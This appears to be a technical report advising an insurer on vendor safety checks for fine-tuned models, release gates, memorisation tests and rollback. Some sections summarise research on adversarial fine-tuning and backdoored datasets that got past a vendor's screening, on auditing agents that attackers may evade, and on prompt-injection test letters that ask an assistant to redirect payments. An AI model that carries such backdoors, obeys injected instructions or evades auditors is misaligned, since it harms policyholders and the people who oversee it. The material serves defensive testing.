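Microsoft says it runs these evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure OpenAI resource, and doesn't store training data for them. It says it logs only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable", and repeats this on its October 2025 privacy page. This is good for privacy, because a claims assistant's test answers could include policyholders' details. But it also means nobody can later look up which answers failed or how narrowly a model passed.

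### OpenAI's checks

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company tests every tuned model for safety. The tests cover 13 categories. Several overlap with Microsoft's four, but OpenAI also looks for instructions for illegal acts, propaganda, advice that breaks its policies, and two grades of "sensitive" data. Each category has its own threshold for failed answers. If a model exceeds any threshold, OpenAI blocks it and lists the failed categories in the job record.

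OpenAI's guide focuses on the finished model, but the company also screens training files, as customers' error messages show. The error is usually that a file contains "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies, which suggests that the company tolerates a few.

In a February 2026 log posted by a user in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds, trained the model for 47 minutes, and only then began to test it. The test's name, "refusals_v3", suggests that OpenAI checks whether a tuned model still refuses harmful requests.

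OpenAI's violence category covers content that depicts death or physical injury, and the insurer's assistant has to write about both every day. OpenAI presumably allows for context, but the insurer can't tell how much.

### What a pass means

A tuned model passes if it keeps certain kinds of harmful content within the vendor's limits in one round of tests. A claims assistant, for example, could pass and still quote the wrong appeal deadline in every letter.

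A tuned model that passes these checks could also be unfair. Microsoft's hate and unfairness category covers hateful or discriminatory language, so an assistant that politely recommended lower settlements for claimants with foreign names would probably pass. Neither company describes testing whether a model reveals its training data, for instance by giving it a policyholder's name and asking for that person's diagnosis. OpenAI's "sensitive" categories might catch some leaks, but OpenAI defines them only as data that violates its policies. It tells customers to run their own evaluations too.

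A verdict without a score also hides gradual decline. If the limit were 5% of answers, a version of the assistant that failed on 0.1% and a later one that failed on 4.9% would both be "deployable", and the insurer wouldn't know that the second failed 49 times as often.

A tuned model can pass a vendor's checks and still have been sabotaged, because someone who prepares training data can hide harmful intent from file screening. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) made eight harmful models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight got past its existing defences. When the researchers ran the training files through OpenAI's public moderation tool, it flagged nothing in most of them. In one file it flagged harmless passages, including some thoughts about death, but none of the harmful examples.

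### Disputed rejections

Customers also complain on public forums that the checks reject harmless files. Readers usually can't see the data, so some of the files may have deserved rejection, but the complaints are similar enough to take seriously.

OpenAI's support staff had recommended its public moderation tool for checking training data, but the tool seems to be a poor guide to what the fine-tuning service will accept. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a user tested every example with the tool, which flagged hardly any of them, but OpenAI still rejected the file. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, another user removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the tool had flagged, and OpenAI still rejected the file. A third user got some examples accepted that the tool had flagged.

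The researcher who started that second thread was training GPT-4o mini to classify political debate, some of it crude. OpenAI had accepted the same task for GPT-3.5. Support suggested removing the offending examples but didn't say which ones they were. A public collection of political tweets also failed. The researcher then asked OpenAI for an exemption and had heard nothing almost three weeks later. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another user reports a file that worked with GPT-3.5 but not with any GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 model.

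Some failures had little to do with the data. A user in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before, and this time the model failed. The dataset only taught the model to plan data analyses. A forum reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. In the February 2026 case, the log listed an "internal error" as the cause, and other customers with different datasets reported the same failure.

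Microsoft's customers have had similar trouble. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes cleaning a file with OpenAI's moderation tool. Microsoft still rejected the file for violence and didn't identify the rows. Four months later, Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported an error message that gave a count of 70 for violence and had a place for line numbers, so Microsoft may have started to give more detail. Ayala's organisation needed the violent examples for its classifier. It had permission to change the content filters on its live models, but this didn't exempt its training data from the checks. An insurer that handles assault claims could easily face the same problem.

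A customer whose job is rejected usually loses more time than money. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 demanded a refund after OpenAI blocked a $500 job for "harassment" in what the user described as examples of a programming language. OpenAI's support chatbot explained that OpenAI had never charged for the job. By then, the user had spent a week trying to start another job.

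File screening may also block training data meant to make a model safer. In the February 2026 thread, one user warned that OpenAI's initial scan can reject files that contain examples of the model refusing harmful requests, because each example has to include the request. If so, the insurer might not be able to add examples that would help preserve the model's refusals.

Unpredictable checks cause the most trouble when the insurer has to retrain. If a claimant asks for their data to be erased and the insurer removes six letters, the other 19,994 have to pass the vendor's checks again, under whatever rules apply by then.

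### Agents that audit fine-tuning jobs

Egler and her colleagues built their eight harmful models to test a more thorough kind of check, carried out by an auditing agent. An auditing agent is a language model that can use software tools and decide what to investigate. Theirs ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

The agent could read individual training examples and get a summary of the whole file. It could ask the base model and the tuned model the same question and compare their answers. It could also run code, and test either model on 330 standard harmful prompts or on versions of them that it had adapted to what it found in the file. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

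All eight attacks came from earlier research. They included the insecure-code dataset that causes emergent misalignment, a backdoored version of it, and lists of numbers written by a misaligned model. The researchers confirmed that each tuned model gave harmful answers under the right conditions, although several looked fairly safe on the standard prompts.

The comparison group was five models tuned on benign data: two general question-and-answer sets, a set on proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

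The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits. For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which made 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows what percentage of the harmful-model audits raised an alarm, depending on how many false alarms the researchers allowed.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
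| Standard harmful prompts only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training file only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| File, and questions to both models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| File, questions and adapted prompts | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| File, questions, adapted prompts, summaries and code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Ten agents and a lead agent, with file and questions | 49.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |

The agent's best detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 56.2%, and at that setting it caught every attack at least some of the time. It had the most difficulty with the lists of numbers, which contain nothing visibly wrong. The standard prompts, which are probably the closest to what vendors use on finished models, caught fewer than one in five harmful models on their own.

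The false-alarm rates are much less certain than they look, because they come from 100 audits of benign models and each audit counts for 1%. A single audit is why the agent with the fullest set of tools drops from 56.2% to 6.2% when no false alarms are allowed. Results were steadier when ten agents audited the job separately and a lead agent read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score.

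Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. An audit that examined the file and questioned both models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the tuning job itself cost $120 on average. Using the team of agents would cost somewhat more than $10.

A vendor would still have a problem with false alarms because most of its customers are honest. Suppose it received 10,000 jobs, ten of them malicious. At the rates in the study, the agent would catch five or six of the ten and wrongly flag about 100 jobs from honest customers. The insurer's job might well be among them, since the agent gave high risk scores to the model trained on proteins and disease after mistaking the training data for false medical information.

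Some alarms about benign models were partly justified. For example, the Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were of little use. Egler and colleagues consider such subtle, accidental damage an unsolved problem for their auditing agent. They also acknowledge that attackers could still often evade the agent, and that a sophisticated attacker might build a dataset to mislead it. A newer model than Claude Sonnet 4 would probably be a better auditor, but attackers also have access to newer models.

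### Who should see the results, and how to appeal

OpenAI seems to have deliberately withheld details from customers about why it rejected their training data. The customer wguo6358 asked in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation* why OpenAI kept rejecting pictures of industrial sites. Someone who appears to work for OpenAI replied that the company had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse", then looked up the file and listed the row numbers of the examples to check. Some of the pictures turned out to contain people's faces, which OpenAI didn't allow, and this explained the rejections.

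OpenAI has reason to withhold exact scores, because an attacker who could see them could keep adjusting a file until it passed. But a vendor can give more detail to customers it has vetted. OpenAI already had a way to vet customers for image fine-tuning. In the *Image fine tuning* thread, the apparent employee mentions a "trust tier", for which OpenAI reviews a customer's intended use and which customers can't get simply by paying more.

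A vetted customer such as the insurer should get the failed categories, the row numbers and its model's score in each category. The vendor can keep its test prompts secret but let an independent auditor inspect them. At the insurer, the results should go to the security team and whoever approves the release, as well as the engineer who started the job.

Appealing a rejection is harder than it should be. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a user trying to build a personal therapy assistant found no way to get the training data approved. Another user, in *How do I appeal when my AI model is rejected?*, asked how to reach a human reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, customers can appeal against enforcement action by email or through support. The page's examples of enforcement action include account restrictions and warnings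 but not rejected training files, so the insurer can't be sure that the process covers them.

Delays matter more now that OpenAI is about to close its fine-tuning service. One forum user reported waiting a month for a reply about a blocked file, so a customer whose file is blocked in December 2026 may not be able to try again.

Microsoft says that only customers with an account team or in an eligible programme can ask to turn off the content filters on live models. Ayala's experience suggests that even this permission doesn't cover training data. Microsoft would probably have to repeat the test to reconsider a rejected model, since it keeps only the verdict. The insurer should save the error message, the job's ID, the settings and the exact version of the file, because the vendor may not have kept enough to reconstruct what happened.

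Before signing, the insurer can ask for a named contact, a human review within a set number of days, and notice before the vendor makes its checks stricter. Without such notice, customers have to guess whether the checks have changed. Lin (2025) asked in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* whether a threshold had changed that month, and a Microsoft forum moderator could say only that OpenAI had "likely" updated its rules.

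The insurer can also test early whether its subject matter is likely to be blocked. It could take a few dozen of its most difficult letters, such as those about assaults and suicide attempts, replace the personal details with invented ones, and submit them as a small tuning job. Passing wouldn't guarantee that the full file would be accepted, since forum users have had parts of a dataset accepted and the rest blocked. But if the job failed, the insurer would know before spending weeks cleaning the other letters.

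## How a customer should test a tuned model

A vendor's checks cover only a few kinds of harmful content, so the insurer needs to run its own tests. These tests form a release gate, which a tuned model must pass before claims handlers start using it.

General safety tests can miss the faults that matter most to a particular business. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SafeTune, a library for measuring and repairing the safety of tuned models. In one case, the researchers tuned a credit-risk model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its score for decision quality rose from 0.341 to 0.524, while its refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop many companies would have accepted. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to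 justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to zero.

Those last percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts. If there were 24, refusals fell from two to zero, which means little, but biased answers rose from 16 to 23, which is harder to dismiss. The base model already failed most of these prompts before tuning, so an acceptance test that measured only deterioration would have accepted a bad starting point.

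### Questions and pass marks before training

The insurer should write down its test questions and pass marks before training starts, because people who have seen the results can easily find reasons why a failed question was unfair. The choice of questions can also change the result greatly, as it did for GPT-4o's misalignment rate.

The insurer should set aside a gate set, separate from the letters held back for choosing a checkpoint, and leave it unused until the final approval test. If the insurer chose the best of three checkpoints and approved it on the same letters, the score would be too high, because that checkpoint would have scored best partly by luck.

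All the letters from one claimant belong in the same set. Otherwise the model could do well on a test letter because it had trained on the claimant's previous one. It makes sense to take the gate letters from the most recent months, since the assistant will have to deal with new claims. With 20,000 letters, the insurer can spare 1,000 for the gate and a few hundred more as a reserve. It will need the reserve if a model fails, because engineers who have studied the failures will tend to fix how the model handles those particular letters.

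### The same conditions for both models

The customer should put every question to both the base model and the tuned model, with the same standing instruction, length limit, content filters and temperature. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token.

Some models write out their reasoning, called "thinking", before they answer, which makes this comparison awkward. Google Cloud recommends turning thinking off or to the minimum for tuned tasks, since the tuned model has learned to imitate finished answers, but the base model may do better with thinking on. The insurer can run the base model twice, once with the tuned model's settings to see what tuning changed, and once with the base model's best settings to see whether the tuned model is worth having.

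A customer can test the tuned model with the live filters on to learn what claims handlers will see. Where the vendor allows it, repeating the tests with the filters off shows whether they are hiding a decline in the model itself.

Google can run an evaluation automatically as soon as tuning finishes. In July 2026 this feature was still in preview and available only in a US region, so a European insurer would have to ask where its test letters would be sent.

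### What the gate should cover

The pass marks in this table are examples for the insurer, not industry standards.

| Area | Test | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 300 gate letters; claims handlers grade both models' drafts without knowing which model wrote them | No wrong deadline or amount; better average grade than the base model |
| General ability | Summaries, arithmetic, contradictory letters, questions outside claims work | At most 2 percentage points below the base model |
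| Harmful compliance | 1,000 harmful requests, some of them written as claims letters | No clear rise over the base model, and no severe failure |
| Needless refusal | 300 legitimate letters about overdoses, assaults and suicide attempts | At most 1% refused |
| Leakage of personal data | Planted strings; prompts with real claimants' names | No planted string above 10 bits of exposure; no real detail that the base model couldn't guess |
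| Fairness | 300 letters, each in versions that differ only in the claimant's name, sex or nationality | No difference in the recommended payment |
| Unsafe actions | Invented claims in a copy of the insurer's systems | No unauthorised payment, message or file access |

Tuning can raise a model's score on the intended task while making it worse in other ways. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports that ordinary tuning on medical data improved a model's answers to medical exam questions but made it less truthful on a general test. Tuning on code improved its programming but increased its stereotype bias. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-8B tuned on medical texts was worse than the original at handling contradictions, extracting information and treating demographic groups alike. These problems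 did not show in its ordinary accuracy scores. An insurer should therefore test its tuned assistant on letters that give two different dates for the same accident, and check whether it points out the contradiction.

Customers need to test refusals on every model, because results from similar models are a poor guide. Seth and colleagues tuned four open-weight models for one epoch on up to five kinds of harmless data. The table shows the change in the refusal rate, in percentage points, averaged over seven collections of harmful requests. A dash means they didn't run that combination.

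| Model | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

After training on code, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate for harmful requests hardly changed, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 78.1% to 13.6%. That drop is much larger than the average losses Han and Takahashi measured in published models, which is another reason not to rely on someone else's figure.

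A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so SafeTune separately measures needless refusals on 1,320 harmless requests that sound alarming. This half of the test may matter more for a claims assistant, because many policyholders will describe injuries but hardly any will ask for malware.

If the assistant can use tools, for example to look up a policy or issue a payment, the insurer should check every tool call against what the claim allowed, as well as reading the assistant's answers, because it could write a careful letter after paying the wrong person. Some test letters should contain instructions aimed at the assistant, such as a request to send all future payments to a new account.

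Training a model for a cautious profession doesn't reliably make its actions more cautious. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models committed fewer safety violations than their counterparts, about what chance would produce (p = 0.451). The smaller version of MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart, and the larger version was safer.

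### What the numbers prove

Suppose the assistant gets through 300 tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the assistant drafted 20,000 replies a year, the result would be compatible with as many as 200 bad ones. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the insurer would need 3,000 tests without a failure.

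The calculation assumes that the test letters are a random sample of the letters the assistant will receive. Thirty letters reworded ten times each are closer to 30 tests than to 300. The bound also doesn't apply to letters deliberately worded to make the model fail, or to a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the sample.

Comparing two models calls for a different calculation. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 harmful requests. On most of them, both models pass or both fail, and those requests contain no information about which model is worse. On 24 requests only the tuned model fails, and on 8 only the base model does. If tuning made no difference, these 32 requests would split roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

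(24 − 8)² ÷ (24 + 8) = 256 ÷ 32 = 8.0

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. In other words, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 200 tests. (An exact calculation gives 0.007.)

The insurer can be fairly confident that its model has become worse on this kind of request. The net increase is 16 failures in 1,000 requests, or 1.6 percentage points. The p-value doesn't measure the size of that increase or how serious the new failures are, and the test doesn't prove that tuning the model again on the same letters would have the same effect.

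A high p-value doesn't show that a model is safe either. If three requests failed only after tuning and one failed only before it, the exact p-value would be about 0.63, even if all three new failures revealed a claimant's diagnosis. The gate therefore needs absolute limits for severe failures as well as comparisons with the base model.

A gate with many parts is also more likely to raise false alarms. With seven independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%. The insurer can reduce this risk by dividing the threshold by seven, to about 0.7%, and should decide this in advance too. The result above would still just meet the stricter threshold.

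### Measuring leakage with planted strings

The insurer could use an invented policyholder to find out whether a vendor had reused its file, and the same trick can measure what its own model memorises. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, set out the method, which for the insurer would go as follows:

1. Choose a format, such as an invented claimant's name followed by a six-digit claim number. That gives a million candidate numbers.
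2. Pick about 20 numbers at random, give each its own invented claimant, and add them to the training file, some once and others five or ten times.
3. Train a test model with exactly the settings planned for the real one.
4. Prompt the test model with each invented name, calculate the probability it assigns to every candidate number, and rank the candidates from most to least likely.

The result for each planted number is its exposure:

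exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank)

A number that ranks first among a million has an exposure of about 19.9 bits, and one that ranks 1,000th has about 10. A number the model has never seen typically has an exposure of 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker would need.

An unseen number has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching 10 bits by luck. With 20 planted numbers, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%, so a reading above 10 bits is good evidence of memorisation.

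The insurer doesn't have to score all one million candidates. Carlini and colleagues estimate exposure from a random sample, although a sample of 1,000 can't directly measure much beyond 10 bits. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) describes a smaller test, with 20 fake network identifiers planted ten times each among 3,000 real records. The researchers ranked each identifier against 100 variants, so exposure could not exceed 6.7 bits.

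If the vendor doesn't supply enough token probabilities for either version, the insurer can only ask for each number many times and count how often the model writes it. This test is less sensitive because a number can rank first without the model ever writing it. In one example from Carlini and colleagues, the planted number ranked first among a billion, but the model's most likely first digit was wrong.

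#### Where to plant the strings

A badly placed test string can make a leaky model look safe. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tuned the open-weight gpt-oss-20b to sort banking queries. They added 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit reference that the model had to include in its answer. In one version, the query also contained the reference, so the model learned to copy it. When the researchers later hid the reference, its median exposure was below 1.2 bits, even after 64 appearances in training. When they instead blanked out the reference in the training queries, the median reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances.

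When replying to a letter, the insurer's handler may copy a claim number from it or add a diagnosis from the claim file that was not in the letter. On this evidence, the added details are at much greater risk of exposure. A test that planted every number in both the letter and the reply would miss this greater risk, so some numbers should appear only in the reply.

A string's position in the training run also affects its measured exposure. With a constant learning rate, strings that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 bits when they came early in training and 13.3 bits when they came late. With a learning rate that fell during training, the pattern reversed, with medians of 8.8 bits for early strings and 1.3 bits for late ones. The insurer may not know which schedule its vendor uses, so it should scatter the copies throughout the file.

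Planted strings can affect one another. Strings that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits on their own, but 13.3 bits in a run that also contained strings with more copies. A single run that mixes strings planted one, five and ten times may therefore exaggerate the risk to details that appear only once. Using a separate run for each number of copies would avoid this, and a tuning job of this size is cheap enough to repeat.

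Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that a low risk in one version of the test is not enough evidence of a low risk in another. Before release, the insurer should also test the real model with questions about real claimants, as it would for an erasure request.

### Why one benchmark, one judge and one run are not enough

After medical tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used collection, but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another collection. A company that tested only with HarmBench might have released the model. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since Seth and colleagues used a trained model to judge the HarmBench answers but checked the AdvBench answers only for standard refusal phrases at the start. The pattern was reversed in their study of a smaller clinical assistant, where the tuned model refused 57.5% of HarmBench requests and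 81.5% of AdvBench requests.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that the choice of benchmark can reverse a safety result. After they tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on school maths problems, it scored as safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another.

They also found a testing failure that changing benchmarks would not fix. Models tuned on multiple-choice science questions often answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge called many of these meaningless answers unsafe. This made one Qwen model seem far more dangerous after tuning, with its measured rate of harmful answers rising from 27.0% to 48.7%. A claims assistant could fail similarly by thanking every customer for their letter, whatever they had asked. The researchers recommend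 measuring coherence alongside safety, and suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the task the model was tuned for. For the insurer, one such question might be a letter asking how to make an old injury look recent.

#### Checking judges against people

Few companies can afford to have people read every test answer, so most use another model as a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers to harmful requests. Deliberate attacks produced most of these answers. On a balanced sample, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. On some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous but wrong, so agreement among judges does not guarantee a correct verdict.

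The result probably understates how accurate automatic judges would be on ordinary test answers, because the researchers only labelled answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out all the plain refusals, which a judge would easily get right. Even so, people considered fewer than a quarter of the flagged answers harmful, so a rise in flagged answers may not mean a rise in harm.

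The insurer should have two people independently label a few hundred of its own test answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include answers the judge passed, because any failures it missed would be among them. If the judge catches only half of the real failures, 300 tests with no flagged failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2%, not 1%.

#### Repeating the runs

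The same model can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent four open-weight models 876 harmful requests 20 times each, at four temperatures. The verdict changed at least once on 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, the verdict changed on 5% to 12% of requests, although the judge caused some of those changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the result of repeated runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen suggests testing each request once at temperature zero, three times at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

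A model's answers can still vary at temperature zero, because other requests handled at the same time can slightly alter the processor's arithmetic. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated a run at this setting, only 12% to 58% of answers were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped. On 1,000 requests, that would be 10 to 43 flips, a range that includes the 32 differences in the McNemar example. Random flips go in each direction about equally often, so a split of 24 to 8 would still suggest a real difference, but a split of 18 to 14 would not. The insurer can measure this noise by running the base model twice and comparing the results.

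Repeated answers to the same request don't count as additional tests in the statistics. The insurer should combine them into one verdict per request, using a rule fixed beforehand. For a severe failure, such as revealing a diagnosis, one bad answer in ten should be enough for the model to fail that request.

Collecting repeated answers from one model also doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Seth and colleagues trained and tested each model only once, with the same random seed, and they warn against reading much into small differences. Given the variation that Fraser and colleagues found between similar tuning jobs, a pass applies only to the weights that were tested.

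### Sign-off, records and repeat tests

The engineer who trained the model shouldn't approve it. At the insurer, the head of claims could sign off on task quality, needless refusals and fairness, and the head of security on harmful compliance and unsafe actions. The data protection officer, whose role under the GDPR is to advise, should give a written opinion on leakage. One senior manager who isn't responsible for the project's deadline then makes the final decision. If that manager releases a model that missed a pass mark, the record should give the reason and a deadline for fixing the fault.

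The record should be complete enough for someone else to repeat the tests. It should include the exact base model and checkpoint, a digital fingerprint of the training file, the training settings, the standing instruction, the filters, the test questions and the version of the judge. It should also include every answer, the human labels, the dated pass marks and the names of those who signed. Some answers may contain policyholders' details, so the record needs a deletion date and the same protection as the letters.

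SafeTune automates part of this. It packages each model as a numbered version, and a "promotion gate" releases the version only if it meets the safety thresholds.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New training run, even with only a few letters removed | All |
| Different checkpoint or base model, or any repair to the weights | All |
| New standing instruction, temperature, thinking setting or filter | All except planted strings |
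| New tool, or wider permissions for an existing one | Unsafe actions and leakage |
| New judge | Rescore the saved answers and check a sample against people |

Repairs also need testing because they can do more damage than the original fault. Tuning had lowered the clinical assistant's refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. A quick adjustment to its weights, applied at full strength, cut the rate further to 13.5% and ruined the model's medical accuracy. A gentler method took about four seconds and raised the rate to 72.0% without ruining accuracy. Only a full set of tests could have shown the difference between the two repairs.

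The assistant may outlast the tools used to test it. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, its hosted platform for building and running such tests. It planned to make existing tests read-only on 31 October and shut the platform on 30 November, and it directed customers to Promptfoo, another testing tool. A vendor may also withdraw the model that judges the answers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* used GPT-5 mini to classify refusals, and OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of that model on 11 December 2026. The insurer should keep its questions, answers and human labels as plain files on its own machines, with a script that can send them to any model. If it also saves a fixed version of an open-weight judge, it can score next year's assistant in the same way as this year's.

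## How to roll back a tuned model, and what vendor retirement takes away

Even a strict release gate will miss some faults, so the insurer also needs a way to undo a release once claims handlers are using it. A rollback returns a live service to an earlier version known to work. Engineers use the word for four operations that fix different faults.

### Four kinds of rollback

The fastest way to roll back is to switch traffic, so that the insurer's software sends letters to the previous tuned model, which the vendor still serves. This takes minutes and fixes a bad release, such as a new version that misreads dates because its newest training letters used a different date format.

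The insurer can also restore an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. This helps if the model trained for too long and started to repeat its training examples or lost some of its refusals. It rarely helps with bad examples, because the model has already trained on every letter in the file by the end of the first epoch, even if a checkpoint is saved then.

Returning to the base model removes everything that tuning added, good and bad. This is simple with an adapter, because training never changed the base weights and the vendor only has to run the model without it. The insurer might do this if the assistant began to behave strangely and nobody knew why. The drafts would lose the house style, and any fault in the base model would remain.

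The slowest kind of rollback is to remove the bad data and retrain from the base model. Of the four kinds, only this one fixes a poisoned dataset and keeps the benefit of tuning. But someone has to find the bad letters first, the new model has to pass the whole release gate, and the vendor has to be accepting fine-tuning jobs.

| Operation | Cures | Doesn't cure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch traffic to an older version | A bad release | Anything both versions share | Minutes |
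| Restore an earlier checkpoint | Too much training | Bad examples in the file | Minutes to hours, plus tests |
| Return to the base model | Any fault that came from tuning | Faults in the base model or the standing instruction | Minutes, if the base is already deployed |
| Retrain without the bad data | Poisoned data; an erasure request | Faults in the base model | Days, including tests |

Suppose the insurer trains version 1 on its 20,000 letters in January. In June it adds 2,000 letters from a contractor and releases version 2, which recommends full payment whenever a certain phrase appears. If the poisoned examples came from the contractor, switching back to version 1 fixes the problem. If they were among the original 20,000, version 1 has probably learned the same behavior, and switching back would only appear to fix it.

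An erasure request can similarly leave the insurer with no older version to return to. If a claimant's six letters were used to train both versions, the insurer may have to retire both. Keeping version 1 as a backup would mean keeping the claimant's data, and switching back to it would put that data into use again. After an erasure, the insurer should fall back on the base model until it has two versions trained without the letters.

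None of these operations recalls letters already sent. The insurer should log which model version drafted each letter so that it can find and correct the affected ones.

### What a rollback needs

The model passed the release gate together with its standing instruction, filters and tools. If the engineers rewrite the instruction for version 2 and then switch back only the model, they get version 1 with version 2's instruction, a combination nobody has tested. The insurer therefore has to restore all four together.

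The record from the release gate already covers the base model, the standing instruction, the filters, the training file's fingerprint and the test results. For a rollback, the insurer should add the tools the assistant could use and their permissions, a list of the letters in the training file, and the adapter (or the tuned model's ID, if the vendor won't release the adapter).

The record should give the exact dated version of the base model, because a short name can later refer to a different version. OpenAI's model pages don't show which dated version a name such as "gpt-4o-mini" points to, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). The insurer can use the fingerprint to prove which file went into a version, but can't recreate the file from it. It can use the list of letters to find which versions an erasure request affects.

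The insurer should keep the record on its own machines. OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts on its platform, but scheduled that feature to shut down on 30 November 2026. A customer that kept its standing instruction only there could have lost the instruction its model needed to work, even if the model was still available.

The older version must also stay deployed and working. On Foundry, Microsoft would delete its deployment after 15 idle days. The insurer can prevent this by sending it a few test letters every day, which also checks that it still works, but the insurer has to keep paying for the deployment.

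#### Google's checkpoints and Microsoft's copies

Each Google checkpoint has its own endpoint, so the insurer can go back one epoch by changing the address its software sends letters to. The finished job's record lists every checkpoint with its epoch and training step, as an example from Google Cloud shows. Before training starts, the insurer has to choose to keep the intermediate checkpoints.

Microsoft lets customers copy a tuned checkpoint to another region or subscription. They can deploy the copy separately or train it further, and deleting the original doesn't affect it (Muralidharan, 2025, *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning*). A copy protects the insurer if an engineer deletes the wrong model or one region fails. It doesn't protect against losing the whole account, because both copies must belong to the same organisation's Azure "tenant". It also doesn't protect against retirement,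 because both depend on the same base model.

Keeping a copy also means that anyone who handles an erasure request has to know about it. A copy of the Swedish model in a US region would defeat the purpose of the insurer's choice of Standard training.

Muralidharan also describes how a customer can get a checkpoint before an epoch ends. If the customer pauses a running job after at least one training step, Microsoft saves a checkpoint that the customer can deploy once it passes the safety evaluation. This makes early stopping, which Schreiber and Goldstein found useful against emergent misalignment, somewhat more practical on Foundry, although the customer would still have to guess when to pause.

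### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of requests while the old one handles the rest. If the new version fails, the failure affects only a few people, and the old version is already running.

Take a company whose assistant answers 40,000 requests a day. It sends 5% of them, or 2,000, to the new version. From experience it knows that about 1% of answers fail, where a failure is something it can count the same day, such as a draft that an employee rejects. If the new version is no worse, the company should expect

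2,000 × 0.01 = 20 failures a day

The number will vary by chance. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of such variation, is

√(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4.4

An alarm threshold of 34 failures is 14 above the expected number, or just over three standard deviations. If the new version is no worse than the old one, the alarm would go off by chance on about one day in 400.

If the new version fails twice as often, the company should expect 40 failures, and the alarm has about an 85% chance of going off on the first day. By then the new version will have caused about 20 extra failures, compared with 400 if the company had released it to everyone.

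The alarm is much worse at catching smaller changes. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the company should expect 30 failures a day, and the alarm goes off on only about one day in four. A second alarm, based on five-day totals, would catch such a change more reliably. At a 1% failure rate, the company should expect 100 failures in 10,000 requests, with a standard deviation of about 10, so it can set this alarm at 131. At 1.5%, it would catch the problem about 95% of the time.

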